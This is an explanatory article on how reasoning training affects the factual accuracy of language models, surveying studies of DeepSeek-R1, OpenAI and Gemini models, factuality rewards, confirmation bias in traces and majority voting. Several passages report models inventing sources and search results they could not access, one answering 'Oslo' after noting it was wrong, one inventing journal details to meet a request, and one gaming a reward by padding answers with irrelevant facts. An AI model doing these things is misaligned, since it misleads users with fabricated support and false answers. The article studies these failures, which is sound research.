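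In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and a reward determines which ones become more likely. DeepSeek sampled 16 responses to each question and scored each one by how many standard deviations its reward was from the group's average. Suppose 4 of the 16 are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right response scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so the method can't supply an answer that the model never produces.

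Distillation, which produced the small R1 models, fine-tunes a smaller model on a stronger model's responses. Those responses may contain facts that the smaller model never learned. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that fine-tuning a model on unfamiliar facts can make it hallucinate more.

### DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3

R1 contradicts itself less than V3 about dates, and it also answers more SimpleQA questions correctly (30.1% compared with 24.9%). It does worse than V3 on Chinese SimpleQA, a similar test in Chinese (63.7% compared with 68.0%).

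The first version of *DeepSeek-R1*, from January 2025, attributes the Chinese result to safety training, which made R1 refuse to answer some questions. It says R1's accuracy would be over 70% without that training. Refusals lower accuracy without adding false statements, so on this account R1 hadn't lost any knowledge.

The current version of the paper gives scores for each stage of R1's training, in percent:

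| | SimpleQA | Chinese SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| **R1-Zero** (reinforcement learning only) | 30.3 | 66.4 |
| **Dev1** (fine-tuning on a few thousand traces) | 17.8 | 58.8 |
| **Dev2** (Dev1 plus reinforcement learning) | 28.2 | 64.2 |
| **Dev3** (fine-tuning on a broader set of examples) | 24.9 | 66.9 |
| **R1** (Dev3 plus reinforcement learning) | 30.1 | 63.7 |

The Chinese score fell in the last stage, when DeepSeek added rewards for helpful and harmless answers. That fits the explanation about refusals, although no stage in the table reached 70%.

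On SimpleQA, reinforcement learning raised the score both times it followed fine-tuning, by 10.4 points and then by 5.2. R1-Zero, which had no fine-tuning, did as well as the finished model. So reinforcement learning on maths and code can't by itself explain why some reasoning models are less factual. However, these scores measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether the later stages also produced fewer wrong answers or just more attempts.

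V3 is an awkward baseline because it had some reasoning training of its own. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), distillation from R1 improved V3's maths. The report attributes V3's initial strength in Chinese to DeepSeek devoting more of the training text to Chinese knowledge, which somewhat lowered V3's SimpleQA score.

OpenAI's early reasoning models differ far more from each other on SimpleQA than R1 does from V3. In DeepSeek's comparison, o1 answered 47.0% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o 38.2%, but o1-mini only 7.0%. This supports the idea that o1-mini contradicted itself about artworks because it didn't know their dates.

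### Long answers

Each SimpleQA question tests one fact, but a biography written by a model can contain dozens of claims, each of which can be wrong.

Chen and colleagues tested this on six sets of open-ended questions. They used VeriScore, a program that splits a response into separate claims, searches Google for evidence on each one and has a language model judge whether the evidence supports it. Precision is the share of claims that the evidence supports, and level of detail is the number of supported claims per response. The table shows averages over the six sets.

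| | Precision (%) | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 55.0 | 30.7 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** (reasoning) | 44.7 | 27.0 |
| **Qwen2.5-32B** | 51.4 | 21.9 |
| **QwQ-32B** (reasoning) | 38.3 | 27.3 |

Both reasoning models had lower precision on all six sets, QwQ compared with Qwen2.5 and R1 compared with V3. QwQ did make more true claims than Qwen2.5. But on LongFact, a set of questions that call for several paragraphs, its averages imply roughly 33 unsupported claims per response, compared with about 12 for Qwen2.5. R1's responses were also less detailed than V3's.

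Readers might not notice the difference. When GPT-4o judged how well each response followed the request, it chose QwQ over Qwen2.5 in 68% of comparisons and R1 over V3 in 55%.

An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false, because the search may have missed the evidence. The search could miss more evidence for a reasoning model's claims if they were more obscure, and no human checked the verdicts. Still, it would take a lot of missed evidence to explain gaps as large as 10 and 13 points.

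### Two studies that disagree

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) groups reasoning models by training method and compares each with an ordinary counterpart on SimpleQA and TriviaQA. The table shows accuracy in percent for six of the twelve pairs, with the ordinary model first.

| | Training | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1** | both stages | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
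| **GLM-4-Z1-32B** | both stages | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| **DAPO-Qwen-32B** | reinforcement learning only | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| **MiMo-7B-RL-Zero** | reinforcement learning only | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| **Distilled R1, Llama 70B** | fine-tuning only | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| **Distilled R1, Llama 8B** | fine-tuning only | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |

All four models trained with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning became more accurate on both tests. The models trained with only one of these stages mostly lost accuracy, and the small ones sometimes lost a great deal. Yao and colleagues conclude that combining the two stages tends to reduce hallucination and that either stage alone increases it.

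This sorting has problems. One of the four successes, Qwen3-32B, compares the same model with its thinking switched on and off, so it can't show what training did. And R1-Zero had only reinforcement learning, yet it beat V3 on SimpleQA by more than five points in DeepSeek's own tests. R1-Zero is also much larger than the three models that Yao and colleagues tested in that group, which have 7 to 32 billion parameters. Size, or the quality of the training, may matter more than the number of stages. Yao and colleagues used models that others had released, and they say that a proper test would control the training data and the number of updates.

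Some of the lost accuracy comes from repetitive reasoning traces. DeepMath-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model trained only by reinforcement learning, kept repeating the same flawed thought in the traces for 17.8% of its wrong SimpleQA answers. The figure for GLM-4-Z1-32B was 5.6%. When asked for a line of dialogue from *House of the Dragon*, DeepMath-Zero wrote an invented quotation over and over and never gave an answer.

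The weight changes also suggest that DeepMath-Zero still stored many facts that it had become worse at producing. If training had overwritten the facts, the models whose weights changed most would probably have lost the most accuracy. But GLM-4-Z1-32B's weights moved almost 300 times as far on average as DeepMath-Zero's, and it gained accuracy while DeepMath-Zero lost 20 points on TriviaQA. This comparison is crude because the models come from different families.

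Yao and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict, from a model's internal state, whether it would answer correctly, and report that one-stage training damaged this signal. That evidence is hard to use because nearly all the classifier scores they print are identical to the same models' TriviaQA accuracies, which looks like a copying mistake.

In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) compared six pairs of models and found much more hallucination after reasoning training on all three tests they used. R1 was among the models that got worse.

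Four of their six pairs are distilled R1 models and the ordinary models behind them. The two studies agree on these, since Yao and colleagues also found that distillation hurts. The fifth pair, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B, also did badly on long answers, but Yao and colleagues didn't test it. Both studies included the sixth pair, R1 and V3, but got opposite results.

The tests measure different things. Yao and colleagues count the questions a model gets right when it has to produce a fact, while Li and Ng count falsehoods. Two of Li and Ng's tests, TruthfulQA and its Chinese counterpart HalluQA, use questions that invite a false answer, such as a popular misconception, and another language model judges whether the response is truthful. In the third, HaluEval, the model picks the correct answer from two candidates, so it doesn't have to recall the answer unaided.

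A model can improve on the first kind of measure and get worse on the second if it becomes more likely to answer, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did when it reasoned for longer. Neither study reports how often R1 and V3 declined to answer, but a greater tendency to make claims would produce this pattern and could also lower precision in long answers.

It wouldn't explain HaluEval, where the model has to choose. Li and Ng read 200 cases in which V3 chose correctly and R1 didn't, and traced most of the errors to a false step in R1's reasoning. Because they didn't read cases in which R1 was right and V3 was wrong, the sample can't show how often reasoning helped.

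### Why rewarding the final answer might cause false claims

Li and Ng offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p and earns 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a wrong answer then produces no update at all, and a right one produces an update of some size g. The average update is p × g, and its standard deviation is g × √(p(1 − p)). Dividing the second by the first gives

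noise relative to signal = √((1 − p) / p)

The ratio is 1 when the model is right half the time and about 10 when it is right 1% of the time, so training on hard questions is unstable. To find the rare right answers, the model has to keep trying varied ones, many of them false. A model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so nothing pushes it towards a different one.

This account explains well why reinforcement learning might fail to correct a false belief, but it's less convincing on why training on maths would create false beliefs about history. The theorems don't cover that effect, and R1's stage-by-stage scores are evidence against it.

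A simpler explanation is that the reward depends only on the final answer, so a trace containing a made-up fact gets the same reward as an accurate one if both reach the right result. Several teams have tried to fix this by including factual accuracy in the reward.

### Rewarding facts

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary model, to reason about factual questions. They first fine-tuned it on its own most precise responses, then used reinforcement learning with this reward:

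reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × B

T is the number of claims in the response and F is the number with support, so the first term is close to precision. The second term rewards detail. B is 1 if a language model rates the response above the original model's and 0 otherwise, which is meant to keep answers relevant. λ and μ are the weights on the last two terms. To make the training practical, the researchers cut the time to check a response from about two minutes to under five seconds.

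They added the relevance term because models found ways to score well on the other terms without staying on topic. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", one early version said he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

The table shows what happened with different weights. The win rate is the share of responses that GPT-4o preferred to the original model's.

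| Terms in the reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** (original model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| **Precision** | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| **Precision and detail** | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| **Precision and relevance** | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| **All three** (λ = 0.01) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| **All three** (λ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

GPT-4o rated the answers of the most precise model lowest because they were padded with true but irrelevant statements. Chen and colleagues chose the version rewarded for precision and relevance as their main model. Its precision is 23.1 points higher than the original model's, and its responses contain 23% more supported claims. They describe a three-part reward, but for their main model they set the weight of the detail term to zero. The model may still have become more detailed because the "+ 1" in the first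 term gives a single correct claim a score of only 0.5, while fifty correct claims score 0.98.

These are large gains for 7,000 training questions. Those questions gave the model little chance to learn the answers to the test questions, so it probably learned to choose its claims better. It is unclear how much of the improvement depends on the reasoning trace, because the main comparison doesn't include a model trained with the same reward to answer directly.

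Short questions leave less room for that kind of choice, and the gains there are much smaller. Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, rewarded facts inside the reasoning trace. A response in the right format earned 3 points if its answer was correct. If the answer was wrong, it earned between 0 and 1 point, depending on how many statements in the trace had support in Wikipedia, with 15 enough for the full point. This reward doesn't penalize false statements, and a correct answer earns the same however much of the trace is invented.

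They tried the method on two 7-billion-parameter reasoning models. For SimpleQA, they calculated accuracy as a share of the questions attempted.

| | Before | Fine-tuning only | KnowRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Distilled R1, SimpleQA** | 1.92 | 4.12 | 4.56 |
| **Distilled R1, Chinese SimpleQA** | 11.17 | 12.70 | 13.90 |
| **Skywork-OR1, SimpleQA** | 5.19 | 4.90 | 4.58 |
| **Skywork-OR1, Chinese SimpleQA** | 13.27 | 14.87 | 16.23 |

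Most of the distilled model's improvement on SimpleQA came with ordinary fine-tuning, and Skywork-OR1 got slightly worse. When Ren and colleagues removed the reward for correct answers and kept the one for facts, the distilled model's SimpleQA score rose to 6.16%, but dropping rewards didn't consistently help on the other tests. With SimpleQA scores this low, it's hard to tell whether the facts in the trace matter. Ma and Hewitt's training on trivia questions also barely changed SimpleQA scores.

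Li and Ng propose a stricter remedy than KnowRL. A verifier compares each sentence of the trace with a supplied document and marks it +1 if the document supports it, −1 if the document contradicts it and 0 otherwise. Training then encourages true sentences and discourages false ones, whether or not the final answer is right. They report that this method reduced hallucinations and improved maths performance in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

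### What the laboratories report

Much of the worry about reasoning models and facts began with OpenAI's April 2025 *o3 and o4 mini system card*, which reports the models' test results. One test was PersonQA, an internal set of questions about people. In the results, which the developer Simon Willison reposted on his blog, o3 was right 59% of the time and hallucinated 33% of the time. Its predecessor, o1, was right 47% of the time and hallucinated 16% of the time, while the smaller o4-mini was right 36% of the time and hallucinated 48% of the time.

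OpenAI observed that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more correct claims and more false ones. If the rates are shares of all questions, o3 left only 8% unanswered, compared with 37% for o1, but it was less accurate on the questions it attempted, getting about 64% right, compared with about 75% for o1.

But o1 and o3 are both reasoning models. The news report *OpenAIs o3 and o4-mini hallucinate way higher than previous models* (2025) gives hallucination rates on the same test of 30% for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-4.5, which are ordinary models. o1 hallucinated less than both and o3 more, so it is hard to blame reasoning training in general.

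OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card, from later in 2025, allows a closer comparison because the family included both reasoning and non-reasoning models. OpenAI describes gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3. Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web* lists these models' results without web access. The table gives them as percentages, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

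| | Right | Wrong | Right, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **gpt-5-thinking** (reasoning) | 55 | 40 | 58 |
| **gpt-5-main** | 46 | 47 | 49 |
| **o3** (reasoning) | 54 | 46 | 54 |
| **GPT-4o** | 44 | 52 | 46 |
| **gpt-5-thinking-mini** (reasoning) | 22 | 26 | 46 |
| **o4-mini** (reasoning) | 24 | 75 | 24 |

In both generations, the large reasoning model gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than its non-reasoning counterpart. Even o3, known for its poor PersonQA score, did better than GPT-4o on both measures.

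The biggest change is between the two small models. gpt-5-thinking-mini got slightly fewer questions right than o4-mini, but its hallucination rate was 26%, compared with 75% for o4-mini, because it declined to answer about half the questions. A developer can evidently remove most of a small reasoning model's false answers without teaching it any more facts.

The same ordering holds when the models can browse the web. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect, compared with 9.6% for gpt-5-main. The rates for the older pair were nearly equal, at 12.7% for o3 and 12.9% for GPT-4o.

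By 2026, reasoning models with a separate non-reasoning counterpart had become harder to find, because laboratories increasingly offer both kinds of behaviour in one model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes an August update that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with newer models, one of which has an effort slider.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has the most useful recent figures. Its two models, Flash and Pro, each have three modes: one without thinking, "Think High" and "Think Max". DeepSeek used reinforcement learning with different length penalties to train specialist models for the different modes, then combined specialists by distillation. The table shows percentage accuracy on SimpleQA Verified. The base model is the model before any of this training.

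| | Base model | No thinking | Think High | Think Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **V4-Flash** | 30.1 | 23.1 | 28.9 | 34.1 |
| **V4-Pro** | 55.2 | 45.0 | 46.2 | 57.9 |

Both finished models score 7 to 10 points below their base models without thinking, but 3 to 4 points above them at the highest thinking setting. The later training may have made stored facts harder to produce directly, and thinking may recover them. However, the base models, unlike the finished models, were given 25 worked examples before each question, which may have raised their scores.

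V4-Pro gains almost 12 points between Think High and Think Max, much more than Zhao and colleagues found when most of their models thought for longer. Think Max also differs in its training and adds an instruction to examine every alternative, so the extra length may not be the cause. These scores count only right answers, so a model could also raise them by guessing more often.

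## How can a long trace make a wrong answer look well supported?

A long reasoning trace can make a wrong answer look well supported because the model generates both the answer and the evidence for it. On a closed-book question, any supposedly recalled document comes from the same weights as the guess it is meant to confirm. A reader may mistake the guess for knowledge after seeing it pass several checks, even though the checks add no outside information.

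### From "maybe in 2005" to "fairly sure"

gpt-oss-20b's traces about John Mylopoulos's AAAI fellowship, which he received in 1993, show this line by line. Zhao and colleagues published the full traces from low and high effort.

At low effort, the model suggested 2011, 2012 and 2014, leaned towards 2012, noted that it was uncertain and stopped. At high effort, it began with 2008, tried 2004 and went back to 2008. The two sets of guesses don't overlap, so the model probably had no stable memory of the date. It also wrote that the AAAI named its first Fellows in 2001, which would rule out the correct answer.

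The model first raised 2005 as a question, then wrote "maybe in 2005". It next produced a sentence giving 2005 as the year and presented it as something it had read. After mentioning 2006, it returned to 2005 and suggested that Mylopoulos's CV might list "Fellow of AAAI (2005)". The next sentence treated this as correct. The model then "cross-checked" the year against a list on the AAAI website, which it couldn't open, and later generated the wording of his entry, including his university and country. By the end it wrote that it was "fairly sure it's 2005", and it gave that year as its answer.

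The prompt included an instruction to answer only if sure, and the model returned to it several times. Each time, it looked for more support and invented some. A model's next words depend on all the text so far, so every sentence that pairs "Mylopoulos" with "2005" probably makes the model more likely to repeat the pairing.

Gemini 2.5 Flash did something similar when asked for the amount of Jeffrey Epstein's bond at a Florida jail in July 2006. With a thinking budget of 256 tokens, it declined to answer. With 512 tokens, the summary of its thinking cites CNN, the *New York Times* and court documents as all agreeing on $2 million. The model had no search tool, and the correct figure is $3,000.

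### Where the wrong answer first appears

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, or to interpret evidence as supporting it. To look for this bias in more than a few examples, Zhao and colleagues measured where the final wrong answer first appeared in gpt-oss-20b's traces. On SimpleQA, it first appeared 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. On FRAMES, the figures were 68.2% and 26.3%. The wrong answer also recurred more often in the longer traces, frequently alongside invented details.

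These positions are relative to the length of the trace, which grew more than eightfold on SimpleQA. If a high-effort trace is eight times as long, 17.2% of it is about 1.4 times the length of a whole low-effort trace, so the wrong answer appeared after more tokens at high effort. The share of the trace written after the model first mentioned its eventual wrong answer still rose, from about 54% to 83%.

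That fits confirmation bias, but it doesn't prove that the early guess caused the later confidence. The model's weights may have made 2005 a likely answer from the start, which would explain both the guess and the support for it. The model also declines many more questions at low effort, so the wrong answers at the two effort settings come from different sets of questions. And the measurement covers only wrong answers, so we don't know whether right ones appear just as early and recur just as often. Zhao and colleagues write in places that longer reasoning "induces confirmation bias", which this evidence doesn't establish. Their abstract says more cautiously that the patterns are "consistent with" it.

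In maths, at least, models also recheck their right answers. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems and marked each place where a model reached a possible answer but kept reasoning. More than 90% of the time, the further reasoning confirmed the answer the model already had, whether right or wrong. So the number of times a model confirms an answer is a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

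Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, estimated a model's initial preference among answers from the probabilities it gave each one without reasoning first. This preference was related both to the reasoning the model wrote and to how it used that reasoning to choose an answer. The evidence is again a correlation, but it supports the idea that a trace partly follows from a preference the model already had.

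### Checking the facts inside a trace

Related facts can help a model recall an answer, but the model may make those facts up. Gekhman and colleagues audited 100 traces per question from Gemini 2.5 Flash to see how much this matters. They had the same model check every fact in each trace separately, this time with web search. People who reviewed a small sample of the verdicts found almost no mistakes. The researchers dropped any trace with no facts or with facts the search couldn't settle. The table shows how often the remaining traces ended in a right answer, in percent.

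| | Every fact true | At least one fact false |
|---|---|---|
| **SimpleQA Verified** | 41.4 | 26.4 |
| **EntityQuestions** | 71.1 | 32.2 |

Difficult questions could produce this gap by themselves. If a subject is obscure, the model will tend to get both the related facts and the answer wrong, even if neither mistake causes the other. The researchers therefore compared clean traces with traces that contained a false fact for the same question. They used only questions with at least ten traces of each kind, and left out those where both kinds were always right or always wrong. They plotted each question's accuracy with clean traces against its accuracy with the other traces. If false facts made no difference, the points should lie around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 for SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions.

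Even on the same question, then, traces with false facts were more likely to end in wrong answers, but the slopes may exaggerate the effect. Accuracies based on as few as ten traces are noisy, and noise in the clean-trace figures flattens the fitted line even if both kinds of trace are equally accurate. An early mistake, such as confusing the subject with someone else, can also cause both the false fact and the wrong answer.

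Gekhman and colleagues also simulated a system that picks which traces to trust. On SimpleQA Verified, keeping only traces that recalled some facts raised accuracy from 27.9% to 30.2%, and requiring all those facts to be true raised it to 31.3%. On EntityQuestions, accuracy rose from 56.9% to 58.4% and then 59.8%. Most of the gain on SimpleQA Verified came from choosing traces that contained facts, and checking the facts added about one point on either test. A real system would need a search engine to check the facts, and it could use the same search engine to look up the answer.

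### How an early mistake spreads

Valid reasoning guarantees a true conclusion only if it starts from true premises. Suppose an answer depends on ten recalled facts, each with an independent 95% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, however sound the model's logic is.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, followed such mistakes through DeepSeek-R1's traces. They asked about RFCs, the numbered documents that define how the internet works, because a claim about an RFC can be checked against its text. R1 answered each question five times. They kept 439 questions that it consistently got wrong and 500 that it got right every time. Each of the 484 questions in a third group contained three false statements, and R1 failed to correct them all in at least four of its five answers.

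In one example, R1 was asked which document RFC 3866 replaced. It gave RFC 3866 a false title about email headers, when the document is really about language tags in a directory system, and then reasoned fairly sensibly from that title to a wrong answer. R1 reasoned that if RFC 3866 changed the rules for email headers, it must have amended RFC 2822, which contained those rules. But a different document later replaced RFC 2822, so RFC 3866 couldn't have replaced it. R1 then "quoted" a search result that it had no way of retrieving, with an author, a company and a date, and concluded that RFC 3866 replaced nothing.

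The researchers split the traces into single claims, which GPT-4o-mini labelled under human supervision. The table shows averages per trace. A reflection is a point where the model re-examines its own reasoning.

| | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | False statements in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claims** | 36.8 | 52.7 | 38.7 |
| **False claims** | 0.3 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| **Reflections** | 4.4 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
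| **Hedges such as "perhaps"** | 16.9 | 37.1 | 25.7 |

Lu and colleagues found that R1 reflected about twice as often when it was wrong as when it was right. The extra reflection may be a symptom of not knowing the answer, since a model that doesn't know has more reason to go back over its reasoning. The questions also differed. Those R1 got wrong were mostly look-ups, such as publication dates, while those it got right were about why something was the case. The figures therefore don't establish the paper's conclusion that reflection amplifies false claims.

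An editing experiment tests cause and effect more directly. The researchers took 40 traces with false claims and located the first false claim in each. They wrote a correction in the style of the trace, inserted it before, at or after that point, and deleted everything that followed. A 14-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 then continued each trace from there. The model accepted 71.8% of the corrections, but only 22.5% of the edits led to an answer without false claims. Earlier corrections had more effect than later ones.

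The success rate was low partly because there were so many mistakes to fix. A trace with a wrong answer contained almost seven false claims on average, and each edit corrected only one. In one case, the model dropped one false claim after the correction, but another remained and made the answer wrong. The model that continued the traces was also much smaller than R1 and presumably contained less information about RFCs, so full R1 might have reached the right answer more often.

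### When the false claim comes from the prompt

R1 was better at catching false statements in the question than its own mistakes. In the group with false statements built into the question, it corrected or rejected 74% of them somewhere in the trace. But it also added more than five false claims of its own per trace and adopted 56% of those. All these traces came from questions that R1 usually failed. On another 92 questions of the same kind, it corrected all three false statements in all five answers.

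One of the failed questions asks why certain network nodes must validate a checksum "to prevent HMAC spoofing". A checksum detects accidental damage to data. An HMAC is a code made with a secret key, and it detects deliberate tampering without the checksum. R1's trace included this point and the question of why the checksum would matter. But the model treated the prompt as something to explain and kept its false premise. It described several arrangements in which the checksum might matter, and ended by explaining why the RFC "likely mandates" a rule that doesn't exist.

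Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, tested the same weakness with 100 questions that people had typed into Google. For each question, GPT-4o-mini wrote a passage that supported a false answer. Given these passages, R1 and DeepSeek-V3 each gave the false answer 78% of the time. Given true passages, R1 gave the passage's answer 70% of the time and V3 69%. The figures for true passages may be lower because of the scoring, which checks whether the response contains the reference answer. The false answers were all single words, which are easier to match.

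In one passage, the Arctic Circle crosses Norway at Oslo. R1 wrote that the circle is at about 66°33′ north and Oslo at about 59°55′, and correctly placed the crossing near the Saltfjellet mountains. It wrote that the passage might be mistaken, but then that it had to go with the text, and answered "Oslo". In another passage, veins carry blood away from the heart. R1 wrote that this was wrong but still answered "away".

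Whether this is an error depends on what the user wanted. The prompt told R1 to answer "given the following passages" and to put a short answer between two markers. "Oslo" is the right answer in a reading test but a bad one for someone planning a trip to the Arctic. Both traces clearly contain the right information, so the answer is better described as following the prompt than as a lack of knowledge. But a user who sees only "Oslo" can't tell which it was. A short warning in the final answer would have served both kinds of user.

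The examples don't show how often R1 detected the conflict. Its responses averaged 219 tokens for false passages and 199 for true ones, so its reasoning can't usually have been long. Asking R1 for the true answer and warning it that the passage might be wrong would show how much of the 78% comes from following the prompt. V3 adopted the false answers just as often, so reasoning seems to have made the conflict visible in some cases without changing how the models resolved it.

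R1 can also build an elaborate theory to make sense of bad information. Marjanović and colleagues gave the model phrases from film reviews labelled positive or negative, with no instructions, and asked for the next label. When they flipped 75% of the labels, the average trace grew from about 400 tokens to 2,400. In one trace, R1 proposed that a phrase was positive if it contained an even number of the letter "e". It checked the rule against several examples, found that it fitted only some, and used it anyway.

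### Satisfying the request

A request that contains no false statements can still push a model towards false answers. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous journal articles on each of 25 topics in computer science. Computer scientists publish much of their best-known work at conferences, so the request was hard to meet. The models had no search tool, and the prompt told them to fill in every field, including the volume and page numbers. Twenty students looked up the 250 records from each setting.

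The table shows the results in percent, first with little or no reasoning and then with more. The last row is calculated from the others.

| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| **Real paper, not from a journal** | 74.8 → 13.2 | 66.0 → 26.0 |
| **Real paper, falsely credited to a journal** | 4.8 → 10.8 | 6.8 → 12.8 |
| **No such paper** | 8.0 → 10.8 | 6.0 → 12.0 |
| **Real journal article** | 12.4 → 65.2 | 21.2 → 49.2 |

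With reasoning, the models broke the journals-only rule much less often but gave more false records. One model listed the paper that introduced Autoformer, a forecasting method presented at the NeurIPS conference, as an IEEE journal article and made up a volume, issue and page range. This kind of error is harder to catch than an invented paper because a search for the title turns up a real paper.

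Reasoning models did trade truth for compliance, as Niimi concludes, but this accounts for a small part of the change. GPT-5.2's rule-breaking fell by about 62 points, while its two kinds of false record rose by about 9 points combined. Real journal articles, which the prompt asked for, made up most of the difference. The number of fully accurate records, whether or not they followed the rule, rose from 140 to 166 for GPT-5.2 and fell from 158 to 123 for Gemini. The increase in invented papers was statistically significant only for Gemini.

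The prompt also gave the models no way to return fewer than ten articles or indicate that they couldn't recall others. Niimi didn't examine the reasoning traces, so we can't tell whether the models changed the journal names knowingly, as R1 did with Oslo, or misremembered them.

### Traces also catch errors

There is good evidence that a longer trace gives a model more chances to notice a mistake when the model can check its work. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took problems in maths, science and logic that nine open reasoning models could all solve. They interrupted each model's own trace at one of five points, inserted harmful or distracting text, and let the model continue eight times. The insertions included wrong steps, false mathematical facts, random characters and paragraphs from Wikipedia.

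In most cases, the models still reached the right answer in at least five of the eight attempts on nearly every problem. Larger models recovered better, and early interruptions did more damage than late ones. Expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check" seem to help a lot with recovery. When the researchers paraphrased a trace without changing its meaning, fewer such expressions followed and accuracy fell. After some insertions, though, recovery more than tripled the length of the trace.

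Reasoning models are also better at finding mistakes in a finished piece of reasoning. Von Recum and colleagues compared thinking and non-thinking versions of Qwen3-30B on locating the first wrong step. In word-sorting problems, the thinking version found it 50.8% of the time and the non-thinking version 2.8%, but on multistep arithmetic the two were almost level, at 76.4% and 76.0%.

These results don't carry over easily to factual recall. One inserted "fact" was that multiplying a two-digit number by 9 gives 10 less than the same number with a 5 in front. A model can disprove this with one example, since 9 × 20 is 180, not 510, but no calculation will disprove the claim that the AAAI named its first Fellows in 2001. gpt-oss-20b expressed plenty of doubt about Mylopoulos too, but it could check its answer only against its own memory.

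Even in maths, models seem to correct their own mistakes less readily than planted ones. In the eight models that Kang and colleagues studied, less than about 2% of the reflections that followed a possible answer turned a wrong answer into a right one. This later reasoning took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Many of the first answers were already right, which left less to correct, and the 2% figure doesn't include mistakes a model fixed before it reached its first answer.

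Thinking may sometimes also reduce confirmation bias. *DERELAB* (2026) tested how models revise a conclusion when new evidence counts against it, and found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. Turning on thinking suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B. The evidence was in the prompt, so the model didn't have to recall it.

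## If a model gives the same answer every time, is it right?

A repeated answer is more likely to be right than one that keeps changing, but models also give some wrong answers every time, so repetition alone can't separate right answers from wrong ones. It is weaker evidence when a model repeats its mistakes more often, and models differ in how often they do. In the best test so far, thinking made mistakes less common but more likely to be the same each time.

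### Why voting works, and when it backfires

Majority voting assumes that sound reasoning leads to the same answer each time, while faulty reasoning leads to many different ones. In the best-known early result, Google's PaLM model answered grade-school maths problems 40 times each. Taking the most common answer raised accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%.

The right answer can be the most common one even if it appears in less than half of the samples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model that is right 30% of the time. If seven wrong answers each have a 10% chance, the right answer will almost certainly be the most common, given enough samples. But if one wrong answer has a 40% chance, that answer will be the most common instead, and drawing more samples makes this more certain.

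The effect of majority voting can be calculated for a question with two possible answers. A model that is right 60% of the time on single tries is right 65% of the time with three votes and 79% with 15. A model that is right 40% of the time on single tries falls to 35% with three votes and 21% with 15.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting hurts small models on most of the hard science problems tested. It also found that neither the agreement among a few samples nor the model's uncertainty about individual tokens predicted which problems voting would help with.

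### Grouping answers by meaning

Semantic entropy turns disagreement into a measure of uncertainty. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes three steps. First, sample several answers. Next, group those that mean the same thing, so that "NBC" and "It first aired on NBC" count together. (A language model checks whether each answer implies the other.) Finally, calculate the entropy of the groups, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i:

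H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Suppose someone asks a model ten times which network first aired Seinfeld, and it answers NBC six times, ABC three times and CBS once. The entropy is

H = −(0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.30 bits

Ten different answers would give the maximum, 3.32 bits. The score of 1.30 suggests some doubt, although the most common answer is right.

Suppose another model answers ABC all ten times. The answers form one group with a share of 1, and log₂ 1 is 0, so the entropy is zero. Ten answers of NBC would also give zero. A system that flags high-entropy answers would flag the first model's answers, even though most of them are right, and miss the second model's, which are all wrong.

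### Mistakes that never vary

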